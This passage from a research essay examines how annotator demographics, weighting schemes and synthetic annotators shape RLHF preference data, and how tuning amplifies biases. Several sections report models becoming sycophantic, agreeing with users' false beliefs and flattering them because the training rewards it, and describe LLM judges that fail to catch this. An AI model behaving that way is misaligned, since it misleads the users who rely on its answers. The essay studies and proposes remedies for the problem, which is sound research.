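**Personalisation.** Giving each user the reply they would prefer is the only option in the table that satisfies both camps, but the model has to know something about the user. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM-X participants were much more comfortable with a system that learned from preferences they had deliberately expressed (average acceptability 74 out of 100) than with one that inferred them from sources such as chat history or demographics (53). Their personalised model falls back on a generic profile for anyone who supplied no training data, so a person missing from the annotator pool would get the pool's common preferences.

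### Should every person count equally, or every group?

A developer who keeps a single model for everyone still has to choose how much weight to give each group. Suppose 90% of a population is in a majority group, where 40% of people prefer reply 1, and the other 10% is in a minority group, where 90% prefer it. If the groups are weighted by population, reply 1 gets 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45% and loses. If they are weighted equally, it gets 65% and wins.

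Population weights estimate what a randomly chosen person would prefer. They give everybody the same say, as in a referendum, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone draws the groups. Equal-group weights give each member of the minority nine times the influence of a member of the majority. They are also easy to manipulate, because dividing the majority into four regions with the same views would cut the minority's weight from a half to a fifth, and reply 1's share from 65% to 50%.

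Equal-group weights estimate what the groups would choose if each counted equally. This makes sense when a reply affects one group much more than the others, such as an answer about Pell Grants or a joke about a particular religion. It also makes sense when the same people would otherwise lose every time. Under population weights, a 10% minority that disagrees with everyone else on a hundred questions could lose on all of them.

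My own example of group shares leaves out how badly each group is served at present, and Ding and colleagues treat that as a separate choice. In simplified form, their objective is

$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{U_i^{\,\rho}}{\rho}$$

where $w_i$ is a fixed weight for person $i$ and $U_i$ measures how well the training labels represent that person's preferences. Setting $\rho$ to 1 maximises a weighted average. Lower values favour people whom the labels represent badly. If $\rho$ is sufficiently negative, only the worst-represented person matters and the weights stop affecting the answer, provided one allocation of labels is uniquely best for that person. Ding and colleagues also prove that maximising a plain average can leave a group below a minimum standard even when there are enough human labels to bring every group up to its minimum. Suitable weights can fix this, but they depend on how hard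 each group is to represent, not on its size.

Population weights may not produce the highest average welfare either. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that under RLHF, the welfare effects of small changes cancel out only on average across the sources of training data, whereas with welfare-maximising weights they would be zero for every source. Giving some people more weight than their share of the population could therefore raise average welfare, although comparisons alone may not reveal whom to favour.

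### Evidence that pooling works well enough

PRISM-X suggests these conflicts may matter less in everyday use than the theory implies. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the model tuned on everyone's pooled choices 4.33 points higher than the standard model, and the personalised model 5.78 points higher. Personalisation added 1.46 points, so about three quarters of the personalised model's improvement came from tuning on pooled choices.

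Other measures gave similar results. When participants saw one reply from each of the four models, they chose the personalised model's reply 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%. After full conversations, the two didn't differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first. Participants said they would pay only about ten cents a week more for the personalised one. Kirk and colleagues found no sign that training on people who want contradictory things made a model worse for each of them, as they had thought it might. The models' relative popularity also didn't depend significantly on the type of conversation, even though some participants discussed subjects that divided their communities.

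The age of the data doesn't seem to explain the small gap, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written about their preferences two years earlier still applied. One possible explanation is that prompts already reveal a lot about the people who write them. If religious users ask more questions about faith, a pooled model can learn to answer those questions the way religious users prefer without knowing who is asking. Another is that nearly everyone rewards many of the same things, such as longer replies. Adjusting for length shrank the pooled model's lead over the standard model more than it shrank the personalised model's lead.

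The average gap could also hide a large benefit for a few people. If personalisation added 20 points for 5% of participants and half a point for everyone else, the average gain would still be about 1.5 points. Because everyone in PRISM-X had contributed to the training data, the study can't show how well a pooled model serves people who were missing from it.

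## How would these failures show up in a trained model?

A developer who has only the finished model must infer the flaws in its preference data from its behaviour. Researchers have measured some signs of these flaws in trained models but have seen others only in annotators, so how those would affect a model is a prediction.

| Problem in the data | Sign in a trained model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
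| Uncorrected shortage of one group | A steady lean towards the groups that annotated | Measured in models tuned on one group at a time |
| A group's annotators differ from its other members | Worse predictions for randomly recruited members than for those on the annotators' platform | Inferred from surveys |
| Large weights on few people | Results that change when others from the same groups replace them | Inferred |
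| Synthetic annotators that follow stereotypes | Differences between groups that are too large | Inferred from their answers |
| Synthetic annotators that answer alike | Narrower replies and excessive confidence | Inferred from their answers |
| Synthetic annotators that favour the first reply | A preference for whatever kind of reply usually came first | Inferred from their choices |
| A taste that every group shares | More of that trait after tuning, whatever the weights | Rise measured, effect of weights inferred |

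### A lean towards the people who annotated

The most direct evidence comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, which tuned seven models separately on different groups' feedback, using equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. The small differences described earlier were 4.9 percentage points in emotional awareness between models tuned on liberals' and conservatives' feedback, and 3.5 points in toxicity between those tuned on men's and women's. Models tuned on White participants' feedback also scored 4.6 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on Black participants' feedback.

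Such a lean can go in a surprising direction. Conservatives and Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than liberals and White participants did, yet tuning on feedback from conservatives and Black participants produced lower scores, perhaps because stricter raters push a model further.

These contrasts are also the largest possible, because each model learned from only one of the two groups. In the A/B pool, correcting group A's share from 80% to 50% moves 30% of the influence from group A to group B. If the effect is proportional, a five-point contrast becomes 1.5 points, which a developer could easily miss.

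Reward models are easier to examine than chat assistants because they score any reply, while an assistant can refuse to answer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys and PRISM. For each question, Elle converted each model's scores for the options into probabilities and measured how closely these matched the answers of different demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

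How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, with scores from 0.73 to 0.93 for PRISM's participants as a whole. But the models tended to match the same groups better. On Pew's questions, the correlation between two models' rankings of groups by how well they matched averaged 0.67, but it was 0.91 for income groups and only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The match was best for people from the American South with less formal education, and worst for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

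One would not expect that lean from pools like PRISM, where most participants had degrees. The measure may be partly responsible. A reward model that scores every option about equally produces nearly even probabilities, which most closely match a group whose members are divided. It would then match groups with firm shared views poorly, regardless of who supplied the training data.

A reward model's bias can also come from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma favoured different values, and traced the differences back to the original language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. To show that annotators caused a bias, a developer therefore has to compare reward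 models that share a base model and differ only in who annotated the data.

A developer also can't rely on a prompt to remove the lean. Elle added descriptions of the target group to the questions in three ways, and most reward models matched the group better without them.

### Groups that a model memorises

A reward model can fit a group's judgements without learning anything that helps it predict other members of the group. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same one-billion-parameter model on 25 different selections of annotators. Each person's comparisons appeared in 20 of the training sets and were absent from the other five. The memorisation score for a comparison is

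$$\text{memorisation} = \bar{p}_{\text{in training}} - \bar{p}_{\text{held out}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability that the models gave to the person's actual choice. If it is 90% when the comparison was in training and 60% when it wasn't, the score is 0.3.

In an English-language part of Community Alignment, facts about the annotator were among the strongest predictors of memorisation, mainly because the models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave, which Zhang and colleagues added to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these annotators did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed.

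This suggests that extra weight may not repair a dataset. The group was present and the models fitted its comparisons, but they still predicted its other members' preferences poorly. Larger weights might only make the models fit the same comparisons more closely. A developer who checked only the training loss for each group would see an improvement whether or not those predictions got better. The evidence is tentative because each comparison was held out only five times and the analysis finds associations, not causes.

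In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of the 21 chatbots had written the replies. The reward models had learned to recognise the styles of popular chatbots, so testing them on more replies from the same chatbots would overstate how well they had learned people's preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on groups of users or chatbots that are missing from the training data.

### Signs that nobody has measured directly

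Large weights should make a model sensitive to who happened to be in the annotator pool. A developer could test this by redrawing the annotators within each group at random, allowing repeats, then recalculating the weights and retraining. Doing this several times shows how much the results depend on particular people.

Because training involves random choices, the developer also needs to retrain on the same people's data several times to measure how much results vary anyway. If a model's win rate has a standard deviation of three points across different draws of people and one point across repeated runs, the choice of people contributes a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 - 1^2}$, or about 2.8 points. Confidence intervals that resample only the test questions, like those for the sortition panels, leave out the variation from the choice of people.

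The effect of stereotyped synthetic annotators would be clearest in separate models for each group. A developer could tune one model on group A's real choices and one on group B's, then tune two more on synthetic choices for the same pairs. If the two synthetic-data models differ more than the two real-data models, the synthetic annotators have exaggerated the gap between the groups. A single model for everyone would overcorrect, giving replies that suit the stereotype of the missing group better than its members.

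Synthetic annotators also agree with one another too much. Suppose 70% of a group prefers reply 1, but 95% of the personas simulating that group do. The fitted reward gap between the two replies rises from 0.85 to 2.94. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives both replies equally often, the tuned model gives reply 1 in 95% of cases instead of 70%. Users would get less varied replies, and the reward model's predicted preference probabilities would be far too extreme.

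If the personas also hold the conversations, they change the replies that get judged. Kirk and colleagues found that, on ten-point scales, the models' replies to simulated users were 0.85 points more specific, 1.25 points more opinionated and 0.41 points more sycophantic (excessively agreeable or flattering) than their replies to people.

Position bias is harder to recognise, because an ordinary reward model scores one reply at a time and so can't favour whichever comes first. Suppose a synthetic annotator picks the first reply regardless of content in 30% of comparisons, and otherwise chooses formal replies 70% of the time. If the order is random, formal replies win 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 70% = 64% of the time, so the preference for them looks weaker than it is. If formal replies always come first, they win 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79% of the time. The trained model would then be too formal,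 and its scores would not show that reply order was the cause.

### How a small tilt grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for when tuning increases an unwanted trait. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its replies. As before, optimal tuning multiplies the probability of a reply with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's replies. Let $m_1$ be that average for replies that agree and $m_0$ for those that don't. The tuned model then agrees in a share $p\,m_1/Z$ of its replies, and subtracting $p$ gives

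$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore grows whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$.

Even a slight bias in the labels can make a model much more likely to agree with users. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and 52% of annotators prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one. The reward gap is then ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. Tuning with $\beta = 1$ raises the agreement rate to 32%, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to 49%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ to 68%. The same mechanism causes preference collapse, but here it magnifies a bias in the labels instead of a real majority preference.

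Gentle tuning favors the kind of reply with the higher average reward, but strong tuning can favor the other kind if a few of its replies have very high rewards. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0, while 95% of agreeing replies score −0.1 and 5% score 1, so agreeing replies have the lower average. Gentle tuning ($\beta = 1$) makes agreement very slightly rarer, but strong tuning ($\beta = 0.1$) raises it from 30% to almost 100%. A developer who compared only average rewards would have expected it to fall.

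Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

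In PRISM-X, real people used the models, and Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the replies on ten-point scales. The two models tuned on PRISM scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend instead of a tool. They were also 0.46 points more specific and slightly less opinionated.

People rewarded most of these changes. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. The increase was 1.11 points for relationship-seeking and 4.88 points for specificity. If these links are causal, the rise in sycophancy added about one point to the tuned models' ratings, so it was only a small part of their appeal.

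Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the tilt in the preference data itself. A language-model grader scored how far each reply agreed with the user's claims:

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
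| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The pull towards agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. But on moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative pools may better capture people's dislike of undeserved agreement.

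That conclusion is premature, because the datasets differ in much more than their annotators. Community Alignment's replies to a prompt all came from one model, which probably explains why so many were equally agreeable. With those ties excluded, the more agreeable reply still won only 52% of the time there, versus 59% in the other two datasets. So ties explain part of the difference, but the wording of the task and the kinds of claims could explain the rest.

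The instructions given to synthetic annotators can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rules rewarded replies that "validate their views". They chose 20 values likely to have this effect, then trained a small Llama model against judges told either to emphasise or to suppress each value. Models trained with the emphasising judges agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the suppressing judges. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps of training and three points after 1,000. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

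### Would demographic weights remove a shared bias?

Demographic weights correct only differences between groups, so they can reduce a taste for flattery only if some groups have less of it and the weights favour those groups.

Some evidence suggests that the taste for sycophancy is widespread. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's replies 9% higher in quality than another model's and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. None of the participant traits tested significantly changed the size of these effects. Modest differences between groups could still have gone undetected, because finding them takes many more people than finding the overall effect.

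Not everyone prefers sycophancy, though. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Demographic weights would help if the other 45% were concentrated in groups that seldom annotate, but would do nothing if they were spread evenly across groups.

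Giving some groups more weight could also change how often a model takes the user's side by changing its opinions rather than the general reward for agreement. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tuned four models towards each of 13 American groups, using replies that expressed the group's most common answers to Pew's survey questions. They then showed the models posts by people whose behaviour an online forum had condemned. Models tuned towards Democrats with DPO tended to validate the writers more than before, and those tuned towards Republicans validated them less. The difference may come from the groups' opinions rather than from a liking for flattery. A model that has absorbed a group's views on family duty, for instance, will judge a family quarrel differently.

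A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative, stops agreement from rising with the smallest change to the tuned model. In the 52% example, the penalty is 0.08, which equals the unwanted reward gap. This method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because people often imply a belief without stating it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest reweighting by the validity of the user's claim, so that agreement gets less reward where the user needs correcting.

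### Why the usual checks miss these problems

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it scores the reply a person preferred above the other one. Raj trained one on 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others, and it was right on 64% of 5,402 pairs. If it were right only 50% of the time for a group that supplied 5% of those pairs, that 14-point loss would lower the overall figure by 0.7 points. Nobody would notice the drop if a tenth of the variation comes from differences between people, because the overall margin of error is then about two points.

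Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A model that gives reply 1 a 64% chance makes the same prediction as one that gives it 55%, but under strong tuning those figures lead to very different behaviour. PAIR's results showed that a correction can change a model's calibration while hardly changing its yes-or-no answers.

Even calibration needs to be checked separately on severe cases. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) added a calibration step to a model that predicts how severe people find cyberbullying. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, improved by 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women. But the benefit disappeared on the 487 severe comments, which matter most when deciding what to escalate. A single calibrated model also can't show which group is right about a particular comment.

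Auditing a model by averaging several measures into one number can hide changes in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues measured sycophancy in seven ways and found that the typical shift was twice as large when they ignored direction as when they let increases and decreases cancel. Nine of the 52 models tuned with DPO had an average shift of less than a quarter of a standard deviation, even though at least one measure for each had shifted by more than a full standard deviation.

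A language model used as a judge can also miss these failures if it makes the same mistakes as the synthetic annotator. Suppose the annotator and the judge each match a group's real choices on 70% of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree with each other on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair. A model that copied the synthetic annotator would then get a perfect score from the judge while being wrong about the group's choices on 30% of pairs.

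A language-model judge is likely to make the same mistakes as synthetic annotators. The simulated users in PRISM-X rewarded flattery much as people did, so a judge may reward it too. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared how language models and people label content for moderation. On the three datasets where it profiled the models, their labels were consistently closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. Using a judge from a different company may help, but different models can make the same mistakes. Validating the judge against a few human experts is also insufficient if the experts don't belong to the group in question.

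### An audit

To find out whether a correction worked, a developer needs to test the model with real people who had no part in its training. The developer should set aside whole annotators from each group, not just some of their comparisons, before calculating weights or writing personas. Some of the test group should come from a random sample instead of the platform that supplied the annotators. Otherwise, the test group will share any selection bias within groups that the training annotators had.

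The developer would then train several versions of one base model, for the same number of steps and on the same prompts and replies:

| Version | Training labels | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Real annotators, each with equal weight | The starting point |
| Reweighted | The same people with demographic weights | The total effect of the weights |
| Shuffled weights | The same weights given to people at random | Whether demographics matter, or just uneven weights |
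| Synthetic | Real annotators plus personas for the missing group | The effect of the synthetic labels |
| Synthetic, no persona | The same additions from a model told nothing about the group | Whether the persona contributes anything |

Each version needs several training runs, with the annotators redrawn as described above.

The first test is how well the model predicts the held-out people's choices. For each group, the developer would report accuracy and calibration, with margins of error that allow for repeated judgements by the same person. Good calibration means that when the model gives one reply a 70% chance, about 70% of the group's choices favour that reply. Raj's test set would be too small for this, because a group making up 5% of it would have about 14 people and 270 pairs, which gives a margin of roughly 10 points on accuracy. With the same number of pairs per person, a five-point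 margin would require about 52 people from the group.

Tuning can magnify errors that are rare in the test pairs, so as well as testing predictions, the developer should have the held-out people talk to the tuned assistants without knowing which is which, as in PRISM-X. Each person should compare all the versions, so that someone who gives everything high ratings doesn't affect the result. Separate tests with false claims would show whether any version had become more sycophantic, and the developer should report each trait by itself.

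The pattern of results would show which failure occurred. If reweighting helps group members from the original platform but not those from the random sample, the annotators were unlike the rest of their group. If the two synthetic versions do equally well, the personas added no information about the group. If a language-model judge prefers a synthetic version but real group members don't, the judge probably shares the synthetic annotator's errors.

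As of December 2026, no published study appears to have made this full comparison. PRISM-X comes closest because real people judged the tuned models, but it included no models trained on reweighted data or synthetic labels, and all its participants had supplied training data. Sana and colleagues trained reweighted models but relied on GPT-5.2 to judge them. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tested predictions of individual ratings by unfamiliar annotators and compared those predictions across demographic groups, but it did not tune an assistant.
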